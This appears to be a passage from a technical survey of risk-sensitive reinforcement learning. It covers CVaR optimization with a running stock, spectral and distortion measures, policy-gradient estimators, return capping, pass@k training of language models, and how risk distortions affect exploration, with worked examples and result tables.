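The algorithm can also settle on the wrong plan in the two-stage problem. If the agent's estimates are based on playing safe, the 0.3-quantile at the start is 0.05. With that threshold, the agent does play safe, which confirms the estimates. Lim and Malik's proof that the optimal distribution can reproduce itself does not rule this out, because the distribution of a worse plan can also reproduce itself.

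Ávila Pires and colleagues instead give the network an input for the running total, which they call the stock, so it can learn a different distribution for each total. The stock is the threshold with its sign reversed, and a stock c becomes (c + r)/γ after a reward r. To get enough varied data, they use stock editing, which rewrites the stocks in recorded experience. The stock usually doesn't affect the environment, so a transition recorded with one stock is equally valid with any other.

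### Which objectives the stock makes possible

The same method can optimize objectives other than CVaR. Ávila Pires and colleagues score the sum of the stock and the future return and ask when an agent can find the best policy by choosing the highest-scoring action in each state.

For this approach to work, the objective must meet two conditions, which match the earlier requirements for mixing and discounting. It must be indifferent to mixtures of starting states and stocks, and indifferent to the discount, meaning that neither mixing returns nor multiplying them by γ reverses a ranking. These conditions are sufficient when episodes have bounded length. They are also necessary, because if either fails, there is a problem in which an agent that acts greedily on the optimal return distributions falls short of the optimum.

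Every expected utility meets the first condition. A utility function f meets the second if, for some constant κ,

$$f(\gamma x) - f(0) = \kappa\,\left[f(x) - f(0)\right]$$

The shortfall utility min(x, 0) satisfies the discounting condition with κ = γ, so the method for CVaR also works with discounting. The squared distance from a target satisfies it with κ = γ². CVaR itself fails the first condition, so the agent uses CVaR only to choose the starting stock and compares average shortfalls after that.

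Endless discounted tasks need a further condition. Suppose an agent only wants its return to be above zero. At each step it can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting one step is always as good as collecting now, since the agent can still collect the reward later, but an agent that always breaks this tie in favor of waiting never collects anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the objective to be Lipschitz, which means its value changes by at most a constant L times the Wasserstein distance between two return distributions. After n updates, the remaining error is then at most Lγⁿ times the largest initial distance. They do not know whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary.

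They prove that any objective that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility, so it remains open whether the method can optimize any other objective in infinite-horizon discounted tasks. It can optimize others in undiscounted episodes of bounded length, such as the objective that equals 1 if the return is certain to be nonnegative and 0 otherwise.

For expected utilities that meet the conditions, the agent can even use ordinary reinforcement learning, with a new reward based on the stock before and after each step:

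$$\tilde r = \kappa f(c') - f(c) + (1-\kappa) f(0)$$

For CVaR without discounting, this reward is the amount by which the step reduces the shortfall. At the choice in the two-stage problem, the safe action earns 0.05 and the gamble earns 0.6 on average, so an agent that maximizes the mean of this reward chooses the gamble. Once the threshold is set, optimizing CVaR does not require a learned return distribution, although the distribution's quantiles are convenient for setting the threshold.

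### Tests in gridworlds and Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN (pronounced "din") by adding the stock to QR-DQN. They trained it 30 times on each of several four-by-four gridworlds, with a random starting stock in each episode.

In the CVaR test, a safe cell gives a reward of 1 and a risky cell gives 3, but the route to the risky cell crosses a square that gives −2 half the time. With γ = 0.997, the safe route returns 0.994, and the risky route returns either 0.988 or 2.982. The risky route has about twice the mean return, but the safe route has a slightly higher CVaR at any level up to one half. The same trained agent went to the safe cell at low CVaR levels and took the risky route more often as the level rose.

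In some episodes the agent earned nothing, which is never optimal. Estimation errors made every action appear to have zero shortfall, so the agent moved at random while division by γ kept raising its threshold.

Another test used the mean of the best fraction of returns, a risk-seeking counterpart of CVaR. The riskiest path crosses three squares that each give a reward of 1.5 with probability one half. An agent that always followed this path would get a return of zero one time in eight, but the trained agent got zero only about 3 percent of the time. If the first square gave no reward, the agent could no longer reach its threshold, so all its actions tied and it chose among them at random. Some of those random moves led to squares with a sure reward, which made zero returns less common even though the agent had no preference for safe squares.

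In the video game Pong, the agent aimed for a chosen discounted score. For targets from −4 to 2, it missed by 0.14 to 0.29 on average, and it could not match these results without stock editing. For a target of 4, it averaged only 2.26, which Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute to too little experience with high scores. They also shortened the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because discounting reduces a point scored at 25 seconds to 0.32 of its value at the start. The results show that an agent can use the stock in a larger environment, but the experiment did not test a risk measure.

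### Spectral measures need several thresholds

Since a spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, it needs one threshold for each CVaR in the mixture. With mixture weights mᵢ, levels αᵢ and thresholds qᵢ, the agent maximizes the expected value of

$$h(z) = \sum_i m_i\left(q_i - \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\max(q_i - z,\, 0)\right)$$

This is a concave, piecewise linear utility function. For the earlier mixture of 70 percent mean and 30 percent CVaR at 0.25, its slope is 1.9 below the threshold and 0.7 above it, matching the two weights in the risk spectrum. Once the agent has passed the threshold, each additional unit of reward still increases utility, but by less than before.

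A grid search quickly becomes impractical with many thresholds. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) returns to alternating between updating the policy and updating h. Its algorithm finds the best policy for the current h, then uses the quantiles of that policy's return from the start of the episode as the new thresholds. The agent's state includes both the reward so far and the current discount factor, because h generally doesn't meet the scaling condition that makes a single stock sufficient.

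Moghimi and Ku prove that each round of exact alternation never lowers the objective, but not that the algorithm reaches the best policy. The two-stage problem shows that it can fall short, since CVaR is a special case of the objective. If the initial policy chooses the safe option, the objective stays at 0.05. If the initial policy instead chooses between the two options with equal probability, the 0.3-quantile of its return is 1, and the algorithm finds the plan worth 0.467.

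In their actor-critic paper, Moghimi and Ku combine the method with TD3 and with TD3BC, a version of TD3 that learns from recorded data and also imitates the recorded actions. The table compares the CVaR of the original and spectral versions of each algorithm. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 100 matches an expert policy. The CVaR level is 0.2 for the simulated robots and 0.1 for a simulated HIV treatment.

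| Task | Learning from | Original | Spectral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah robot | interaction | 76.4 | 93.3 |
| Hopper robot | interaction | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| Walker2D robot | interaction | 67.0 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah robot | recorded data | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| Hopper robot | recorded data | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Walker2D robot | recorded data | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| HIV treatment | recorded data | 37.3 | 43.7 |

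The gains from interaction on HalfCheetah and Walker2D are large compared with the variation between the five training runs. For the robots trained on recorded data, none of the three differences exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the low quantiles, which matter most to these objectives, are the least accurate because they are estimated from few samples. The original algorithms learn only the mean return, so part of any gain may come from learning a distribution.

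A cleaner comparison, on a simulated trading task, used two versions of TD3 that differed only in whether they applied the risk measure to the whole episode or afresh in each state. The per-state version was more conservative and had a lower mean return. Another comparison on the same task used a whole-episode agent and a greedy agent built on a different algorithm, both trained for CVaR at level 0.2. They reached about the same CVaR at that level, but the whole-episode agent had a higher mean return.

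Moghimi and Ku also trained portfolio agents on recorded trading of US stocks, gold and cash, then tested them on the last fifth of 2005 to 2024. An objective weighted 20 percent on the mean and 80 percent on CVaR raised the CVaR score from 0.8 to 30.7 and lowered the mean score from 100 to 85. Optimizing CVaR alone gave a CVaR score of 33.2, but the standard deviation between training runs was 40.6, so keeping some of the mean in the objective made training more reliable.

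### Tracking a risk level instead

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding a different variable to the state, the changing CVaR level that describes a precommitted agent. This is sound for a fixed policy, because we can divide the worst fraction α of the episode's outcomes among the possible next states and compute a CVaR in each, at a level that depends on that state's share. The correct division is the one that gives the lowest total.

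The trouble starts when the agent chooses a policy by the same recursion. Suppose a coin flip leads on tails to a sure 10, and on heads to a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble on 0 or 20 at even odds. At level 0.5, playing safe has a CVaR of 4 and gambling has a CVaR of 5. The table shows the value of each plan for three ways of dividing the worst half of the episode:

| Share of the worst half that follows heads | CVaR level after heads | Gamble | Play safe | Better of the two |
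|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 62.5% | 0.625 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The true CVaR of each plan is the lowest number in its column, so the best plan has a CVaR of 5. The recursion instead takes the better action for each division and then the lowest result, which is 6.25, as if the agent could see the division before acting. If the agent could take a sure 6 instead of the coin flip, following the recursion would lead it to reject the 6, even though no plan in the original problem has a CVaR above 5.

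Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) identified this kind of failure in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Earlier work had claimed that the method finds the optimal policy if the grid of risk levels is fine enough. Hau and colleagues show that it can miss the optimum for CVaR however fine the grid, because the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over divisions can change the result. A similar recursion does work for value at risk.

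With a running threshold, the agent solves the coin-flip problem correctly. The best threshold is 10. After heads, the gamble has an average shortfall of 5, compared with 6 for the sure payment, so the agent gambles and gets a CVaR of 5. The order of optimization doesn't matter because the agent maximizes over both the threshold and the policy.

Changing risk levels can still help explain a policy found by another method. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku use the learned return distributions to compute which mixture of CVaRs the agent is in effect maximizing at each point. That mixture depends on past rewards, so the same agent can be cautious on one visit to a state and nearly risk-neutral on the next. Tests of such an agent therefore need to vary its past rewards as well as its starting state.

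## Policy gradients for distorted objectives

Policy gradient methods can improve a risk objective for a whole episode without a Bellman equation. The policy, usually a neural network, has parameters θ that set the probability of each action. The agent plays a batch of complete episodes, estimates how a small change in θ would change the objective, and moves θ in the direction that improves it. This method compares whole policies from the start of the episode, so it never has to rank actions by the risk of the rest of the episode, which is the step where greedy selection fails.

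In exchange, gradient ascent can get stuck at a local optimum. In the two-stage problem from earlier sections, the agent reaches a choice with probability 0.4 between a sure 0.05 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.6. If the policy gambles there with probability p, its static CVaR at level 0.3 is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.3} = \begin{cases} 0.05 - 0.027\,p & \text{if } p \le 0.417 \\ 0.733\,p - 0.267 & \text{if } p \ge 0.417 \end{cases}$$

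Gradient ascent from p = 0.5 leads to p = 1 and a CVaR of 0.467, but from p = 0.4 it lowers p and ends at a CVaR of 0.05.

The search also covers only the policies that the function can represent. The best policy for static CVaR may depend on past rewards, so *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) adds the running total of rewards to the state.

### From sorted episodes to a gradient

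Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, derive the gradient for any smooth distortion. They apply a function g to the probability of exceeding x, so g(s) = 1 − h(1 − s). If returns lie between −M and M, the objective is

$$\rho_g(\theta) = \int_{-M}^{0}\left[g(1-F_\theta(x)) - 1\right]dx + \int_0^M g(1-F_\theta(x))\,dx$$

The parameters affect this expression only through the cumulative distribution function F, so the chain rule gives

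$$\nabla\rho_g(\theta) = -\int_{-M}^{M} g'(1-F_\theta(x))\,\nabla F_\theta(x)\,dx$$

The minus sign appears because a higher probability of ending below x lowers the objective. The slope g′ weights this effect at each x.

The agent can estimate ∇F without a model of the environment. F(x) is the total probability of all episodes with a return of at most x. Each episode's probability is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. Taking the gradient of the logarithm therefore removes the transition probabilities:

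$$\nabla F_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le x\}\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t|S_t)\Big]$$

The sum inside the expectation is the episode's score, a direction in which moving θ makes that episode more likely. Estimators built this way are called likelihood-ratio estimators.

Now sort m episodes from the worst return R₍₁₎ to the best R₍ₘ₎. Between the i-th return and the next, the estimated F is i/m, so the integral becomes a sum. The gradient estimate is the average of the m scores, each multiplied by a coefficient:

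$$c_j = -\sum_{i=j}^{m-1}\left(R_{(i+1)}-R_{(i)}\right)g'\!\left(1-\tfrac{i}{m}\right) - \left(M-R_{(m)}\right)g'(0)$$

The last term is the same for every episode and makes no difference on average, because the expected score is zero. With g(s) = s³, which is the power distortion with η = −2, four episodes get these coefficients if M = 20:

| Return | Coefficient under the mean | Coefficient under g(s) = s³ |
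|---|---|---|
| −10 | −30 | −23.4 |
| 0 | −20 | −6.6 |
| 5 | −15 | −2.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Both updates favor the episode that returned 20. Under the mean, the update pushes away from the episode that returned 0 two thirds as strongly as from the one that returned −10. Under the cubic distortion, this ratio is 28 percent, so most of the update goes toward avoiding the worst episode.

The estimate is biased because the agent evaluates g′ at an estimated F. Its mean squared error is still at most a constant divided by m. That constant grows with the steepness and curvature of g, and is about 14 times as large for the cubic distortion as for the mean. The proof requires g to have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes CVaR, whose g has a kink, and Wang's distortion, whose slope is unbounded.

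Vijayan and Prashanth give five example functions, all concave. Each makes the agent risk-seeking because g acts on the probability of exceeding a return.

### Convergence rates and a second-order method

Vijayan and Prashanth prove that with N updates, a step size of 1/√N and √N episodes per update, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The gradient can be near zero close to a local maximum, but also close to a saddle point, where some directions still lead upward.

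Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, also estimate the second derivatives of the objective and add a cubic penalty on large steps, which lets the algorithm escape saddle points. To reduce the length of the gradient to ε, it needs a number of episodes proportional to ε^(−3.5). The comparable bound for the 2021 method is about ε^(−6). Their comparison table lists ε^(−2) for that method because the figure counts updates instead of episodes and uses ε for the squared length. Halving the permitted gradient length therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 64 under the 2021 bound and by about 11 under the new one.

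The experiments used risk-seeking objectives. On a grid beside a cliff, agents trained to maximize the Gini deviation of their return took the shortest path, along the edge:

| Agent | Mean return | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, first-order | −16.2 | −22 | −16 |
| Risk-neutral, second-order | −16.0 | −24 | −16 |
| Gini deviation, first-order | −14.1 | −123 | −12 |
| Gini deviation, second-order | −13.6 | −123 | −12 |

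On a simulated humanoid robot, the mean return was 103 under the ordinary objective, 114 under the expected best of two episodes, and 125 under Gini deviation.

The Gini result is surprising because Gini deviation measures only spread, not the mean. A likely explanation is the simplified estimator used in these experiments, which multiplies each episode's score by its return and by g′(1 − i/m). The printed formula does not estimate the objective's gradient. Suppose a policy returns −1 or −2 with equal probability and the objective is the expected best of two. Raising the probability of −1 improves the objective at a rate of 1, but the simplified formula gives −0.5 on average, so the agent would learn to prefer −2. When returns are positive, as they were for the humanoid, the formula tends to favor high-return episodes even if the objective measures only spread. The experiments are therefore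 better evidence about this way of weighting episodes than about the objectives.

### Why CVaR is the hard case

The standard estimator for CVaR at level α (Tamar et al., 2015) gives an episode with return R the coefficient (R − q)/α if R is at most the batch's α-quantile q, and zero otherwise. A batch of 200 episodes therefore supplies 10 useful ones at level 0.05, and a batch of 400 supplies only 4 at level 0.01. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same effective sample size, αN out of N episodes, for agents that must keep the CVaR of a cost below a limit.

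A small sample makes the gradient noisy, and a flat tail can make it vanish. If the worst 25 percent of episodes all have the same return, then at level 0.05 every episode in the tail has R = q and a coefficient of zero. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent may already be playing some excellent episodes, but it learns nothing from them because they lie outside the tail.

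They prove that if the worst fraction β of returns are identical, with β > α, the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability of escape is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely, because a more accurate quantile estimate is more likely to fall inside the flat part.

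The problem appeared in their Guarded Maze. Reaching the goal adds 16 points, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard imposes a random penalty that averages 32. The short path has the higher mean return, while the long path around the zone has the higher CVaR at 0.05. During training with the standard CVaR gradient, up to half the episodes in a batch took the long path, but none of them was among the worst 5 percent. In most updates, the worst episodes had all wandered without reaching the goal or meeting the guard, so each returned −32 and the gradient was zero.

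### Harder conditions and a gradual risk level

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first starts training at risk level 1, where the agent maximizes the mean, and lowers the level steadily to its target over the first 80 percent of training. The agent therefore sees successful episodes early on.

The second remedy is importance sampling, which makes difficult conditions more common in training and weights the episodes to correct for the change. If the sampler raises the chance of a guard from 0.2 to 0.6, each episode with a guard gets a weight of 1/3 and each episode without one gets a weight of 2. The sampler keeps shifting the conditions toward those that produce the lowest returns. If it could draw episodes exactly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value, which would make up for the discarded episodes.

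In the maze, the agent needed both remedies to learn the long path. With the sampler alone, it failed in the same way as under the standard method. With the gradual level alone, it settled on the short path, which is the best policy for the mean, and stayed there as the level fell.

The other two tests were less artificial. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in about 4 percent of episodes. At level 0.01, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 percent compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR agent did worse than a risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. In a task of allocating servers to user requests, the standard CVaR agent ran eight servers at all times, while the combined method ran five and added more at peak load.

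The sampler needs some control over the training environment, and someone has to choose which conditions it may vary. Varying them is easy in a simulator but often impossible with recorded data or a physical system.

### Mixing policies and capping returns

*Mixture policies* avoid this requirement by combining a risk-neutral part with a risk-averse part. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) proposes them for problems where the agent needs to be careful only in some states. In the other states, the risk-neutral part can learn from all the episodes.

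Return capping keeps every episode and limits the high returns instead of discarding them. The agent maximizes the mean of min(R, C) for some cap C. Since

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)] = C - \mathbb{E}[\max(C-R,\,0)]$$

this is the same as minimizing the average shortfall below a threshold, the approach from the previous section. Mead and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes the capped mean also maximizes CVaR, provided C is the α-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy.

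That quantile is unknown, so the agent moves the cap toward the α-quantile of its current returns after each update. In the two-stage problem, this can leave the agent stuck on the safe plan, just as resetting the threshold did. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, usually a little above the return of a policy that does nothing. In the two-stage problem, any minimum between 0.083 and 1 would lead the agent to gamble.

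They compared return capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits the size of each policy change) to the worst episodes only. They also made the Guarded Maze harder by removing the limit on step costs. The table shows what the six training runs of each method learned at level 0.05:

| Method | Long path | Short path | Did not reach the goal |
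|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a six-round betting game with an 80 percent chance of winning each bet, the standard CVaR agent learned to bet nothing, while return capping found a policy with a higher CVaR at level 0.2. On a road-navigation task, two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the destination. When Mead and colleagues excluded those two runs, CVaR-PPO nearly matched return capping.

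The minimum cap has to be set carefully. In both versions of the maze, the theoretically correct value worked worse than a much lower one, because with the correct value the agent found the short path first and stayed with it. In a simulated lunar landing, the "do nothing" minimum did not work reliably, so the agent first had to train for 400,000 steps on the risk-neutral policy to get a usable value. Landing on the right earned an extra reward with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. Return capping learned to land safely on the left. The mixture method ended up with the risk-neutral policy, which is plausible if the two parts of the mixture favor landing on opposite sides. The paper does not compare return capping with the combined method of Greenberg and colleagues, so it remains unclear which remedy works better when the training conditions are adjustable.

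*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a value-at-risk term to the CVaR objective. Dynamic programming can optimize value at risk, so the extra term lets the agent learn from more of its data. It is unknown whether the algorithm converges from an arbitrary starting estimate. Moghimi and Ku cite blindness to success as one reason to replace CVaR with another spectral measure, such as a mixture of CVaR and the mean.

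### Prospect theory

In 2016, Prashanth and colleagues optimized an objective from cumulative prospect theory by perturbing the policy's parameters. Their algorithm shifts all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, estimates the objective after each shift, and moves the parameters in the better direction. This works for any objective that the agent can estimate from complete episodes.

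Vijayan and Prashanth (2022), in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, extend the idea to a broad class of risk measures, including mean-variance, and prove a convergence rate. Each update tries n random directions and runs m episodes on each side of the current policy, so n = 10 and m = 100 require 2,000 episodes. A variant that reuses episodes from another policy needs only m per update. They point out that the 2016 guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training and requires the objective to be three times differentiable in the policy's parameters, which is hard to check. Their rate for distortion measures does not obviously carry over to prospect theory, because the usual CPW curve is infinitely steep at both ends.

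### The best of k answers

Policy gradients are also a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. An episode is one answer, and the return is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Developers often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. For a problem with success rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a success rate of 0.1 gives a pass@8 of 0.57.

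Pass@k is a distorted expectation. The best of k answers scores at most x only if all k do, which has probability F(x)ᵏ. The expected best score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(R_1,\dots,R_k)] = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(t)\,d(t^k)$$

The distortion function is h(t) = tᵏ, the risk-seeking power distortion with η = k − 1. Training a model for pass@k therefore optimizes a rank-dependent objective that gives extra weight to the model's best answers.

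Suppose a model can write either an answer that always scores 0.6 or one that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The first has a higher mean score (0.6 versus 0.3), but the second has a higher expected best score among eight independent samples (about 0.94 versus 0.6).

With only right and wrong answers, pass@k ranks policies for a single problem exactly as the success rate does. The two objectives come apart when one model has to serve many problems, because pass@k changes how much each problem counts. The last column shows how fast pass@8 rises with p:

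| Success rate p | pass@8 | 8(1 − p)⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | nearly 1 | 0.0000008 |

Training for pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. It also rewards variety. Suppose method X solves 60 percent of a group of problems, method Y solves the other 40 percent, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds. Always using X gives the best single-answer accuracy, 0.6, but pass@8 is also 0.6. Using X about half the time and Y otherwise raises pass@8 to 0.996 and lowers single-answer accuracy to 0.5.

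This preference for variety depends on applying the distortion h to each problem separately and then averaging. If the designer instead applied h once, to the score on a randomly drawn problem, only the overall success rate would matter, and always using X would be best.

Pass@k training can be risk-neutral. If a developer will run k attempts and a checker will pick out a correct one, maximizing pass@k maximizes the average final result. But if users get only one answer, the same training gives up single-attempt accuracy for a higher chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which doesn't benefit them.

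### Training methods and results

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with the first method for optimizing pass@k with reinforcement learning, and Walder and Karkhanis with extending it to scores other than 0 and 1. To make training more stable, it also proposes an estimator whose learning signal averages zero.

The gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient times k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) turns this into an unbiased estimate by weighting each correct answer by the estimated probability that k − 1 other answers would all fail. If one of 16 answers is correct and k = 4, its weight is 1. If 12 are correct, each has a weight of 4/455, or about 0.009. If fewer than k − 1 answers are wrong, the weight is zero.

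A method by Chen and colleagues, whose formulas appear in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For k = 4 and groups of 16, the advantages are:

| Correct answers | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | Pass@4: correct | Pass@4: wrong |
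|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 1.73 | −0.12 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

If we measure the signal from a problem by summing the absolute values of its 16 advantages, GRPO gives the easier problem 1.8 times as much signal as the harder one, and pass@4 training gives it about a sixth as much. Pass@4 training also divides by a standard deviation, so it does not follow the gradient of pass@4 exactly.

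*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that training for pass@k keeps a model's answers diverse and leads it to solve more problems. But a rise in pass@k does not by itself require such an objective. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses pass@k to evaluate Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model, on five benchmarks after 8,000 training updates. These are the scores in percent for the untrained model, for GRPO, and for the paper's own method, GGPO:

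| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.2 | 47.4 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 61.4 | 69.4 |
| GGPO | 46.6 | 66.2 | 73.9 |

GRPO's gain shrinks from 23 points at k = 1 to 7 points at k = 32, so much of its improvement comes from more reliably solving problems that the untrained model could already solve occasionally. GGPO keeps a gain of 11 points at k = 32. The table's results come from a single training run per method on one small model.

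### Risk-averse training with right-or-wrong rewards

A CVaR objective has the opposite effect on such problems. The CVaR at level α of a reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)$$

With a binary reward, CVaR at level 0.1 stays at zero until the model solves the problem more than 90 percent of the time. Below that rate, the worst tenth of answers are all wrong and earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from its correct answers. Applying CVaR to the total score over several problems, or using rewards with more than two values, would make outcomes in the tail vary more.

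Some risk-sensitive methods use exponential utility instead of a distortion. Vijayan and Prashanth cite Borkar's 2002 Q-learning algorithm as an example. In a policy gradient, exponential utility weights each episode by a function of its own return, so the algorithm doesn't have to sort the batch or estimate a quantile. On right-or-wrong problems, the entropic measure with θ = −2 rises at a rate of 3.2 when p is near 0 and 0.43 when p is near 1. Like pass@k, it gives more weight to improvement on hard problems, but its weight on easy ones never falls to zero.

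## Effects on exploration

A reinforcement learning agent sees the results only of the actions it takes, so a distortion that changes those actions also changes the agent's training data and what it learns. Some developers use distortions for this reason alone, even though their only final goal is a high average return.

### Two channels

A distortion can affect which action the agent takes, and so which outcomes it observes. It can also affect which next action the agent uses to compute its learning targets.

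Suppose an action leads to a state with a choice between a sure 0.1 and a coin flip between −1 and 1. An agent that averages only the better half of outcomes values the flip at 1 and chooses it. If the distortion affects only behavior, and the targets assume the choice with the highest mean, the agent passes back a value of 0.1. It gambles during training but still learns correct risk-neutral values. If the distortion also picks the action in the targets, the agent passes back an equal chance of −1 or 1, which has a mean of 0. If a developer then switched the distortion off, the agent would choose a sure 0.05 elsewhere over this state, at least until it had relearned the values.

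The IQN agent of Dabney and colleagues uses the distorted policy both to collect data and to compute targets. This makes its scores harder to interpret, since an improvement could come from better data, different targets, or better action choices after training.

### Optimism about noise

Many exploration methods follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent treats an unfamiliar action as if it were as good as the evidence allows. If the action turns out to be worse, the agent lowers its estimate after trying it.

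Part of the spread in a learned return distribution is randomness that more data will not remove, so an agent that uses the upper half as an optimistic estimate can keep favoring a random option when it has nothing left to learn about it. In the example, the agent has nothing to discover about the coin flip. The better half of outcomes is still worth 1 after every flip, so the agent always prefers the flip to the sure 0.1 and loses 0.1 per choice on average.

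Mavrin and colleagues, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, showed the same failure with ten slot machines. They drew the machines' mean payoffs from a standard normal distribution, then gave the best machine a standard deviation of 1 and the others 5. Their simple agent picked the machine with the highest mean plus c standard deviations, and it kept choosing noisy machines. With c = 1, the best machine would need a mean 4 higher than the runner-up's to be chosen, but the average gap between the top two of ten such draws is about 0.54.

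### Pessimism about bad luck

A risk-averse agent underestimates actions, and this error is harder to correct than overestimation because the agent stops collecting the data that would show it. An agent that overestimates an action tries it and corrects its estimate from the results.

Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 0.1. The action has both the higher mean (0.8) and the higher CVaR at level 0.5 (0.6). An agent that tries the action first and then always chooses the option with the higher estimated CVaR will abandon the action permanently if any of the first four trials pays −1, which happens 34 percent of the time. If the agent compares estimated means instead, a single −1 is enough to make it abandon the action only in the first two trials, which happens 19 percent of the time.

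Schubert and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their adaptive agent, which lowers its CVaR level in unfamiliar states. On a simulated four-legged robot with fixed dynamics, the worst-performing runs also had the most cautious risk levels. In the successful run, the agent learned to walk around step 150,000 and then began reaching new states.

Pessimism can reduce exploration, but *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) reports that moderately pessimistic weights improved it in six Safety Gym environments, which are simulated robot tasks with hazards. The paper's method uses policy gradients, so the agent draws its actions at random and is less likely to stop trying an action after one bad result. Extra weight on bad episodes may also discourage behavior that keeps failing.

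### Fixed distortions on Atari

Dabney and colleagues tested fixed distortions on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. They evaluated every agent by its mean score, regardless of the objective it maximized in training. They expected the risk-seeking agent, which used Wang's distortion with η = 1.5, to explore more. Half of the quantile levels this agent sampled came from the top 7 percent of the return distribution.

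The risk-seeking agent never clearly beat the risk-neutral agent, and it did significantly worse on three of the six games tested. Both risk-averse agents did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, which used CVaR at level 0.1, lost some performance on Q\*bert and Space Invaders.

Dabney and colleagues leave open why the gains occur. One of their guesses is that risk aversion works as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games. If so, the gains should not appear in tasks where surviving longer earns nothing extra. Six games are too few to show which distortions help in general, and the risk-averse agent did worse in Lim and Malik's later test on Asterix, described earlier.

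### A bonus that fades

Mavrin and colleagues kept the optimism but made it fade. Their agent, DLTV (decaying left truncated variance), takes the action with the highest value of

$$\bar\theta + c_t\,\sigma_+, \quad \sigma_+^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=N/2}^{N}\left(\theta_{N/2} - \theta_i\right)^2, \quad c_t = c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

Here the θᵢ are the N learned quantiles, θ̄ is their mean, and σ₊ measures how far the upper half spreads above the median. The multiplier c_t shrinks at about the same rate as the errors in estimated quantiles. For the coin flip between −1 and 1, σ₊ is 1, so the agent switches to the sure 0.1 once c_t drops below 0.1. With c = 50, the value used on Atari, that happens after about 3.8 million steps.

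The bonus uses only the upper half of the learned distribution because learned distributions are often lopsided. In a test with skewed payoffs, it did much better than a bonus based on the full variance. That result is puzzling because the printed set-up gives the best machine a long lower tail and the others a long upper tail. The upper-tail bonus should then be nearly six times as large for the others as for the best machine, while the full variance is the same for all of them.

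On 49 Atari games, DLTV's average gain over QR-DQN was 483 percent in reward collected over the whole of training. It beat QR-DQN on 12 of 14 hard games. An average of relative gains can depend heavily on a few games where the baseline scores almost nothing, and the paper singles out a big win on Venture. On that game, the agent did much worse when the multiplier was held constant instead of fading.

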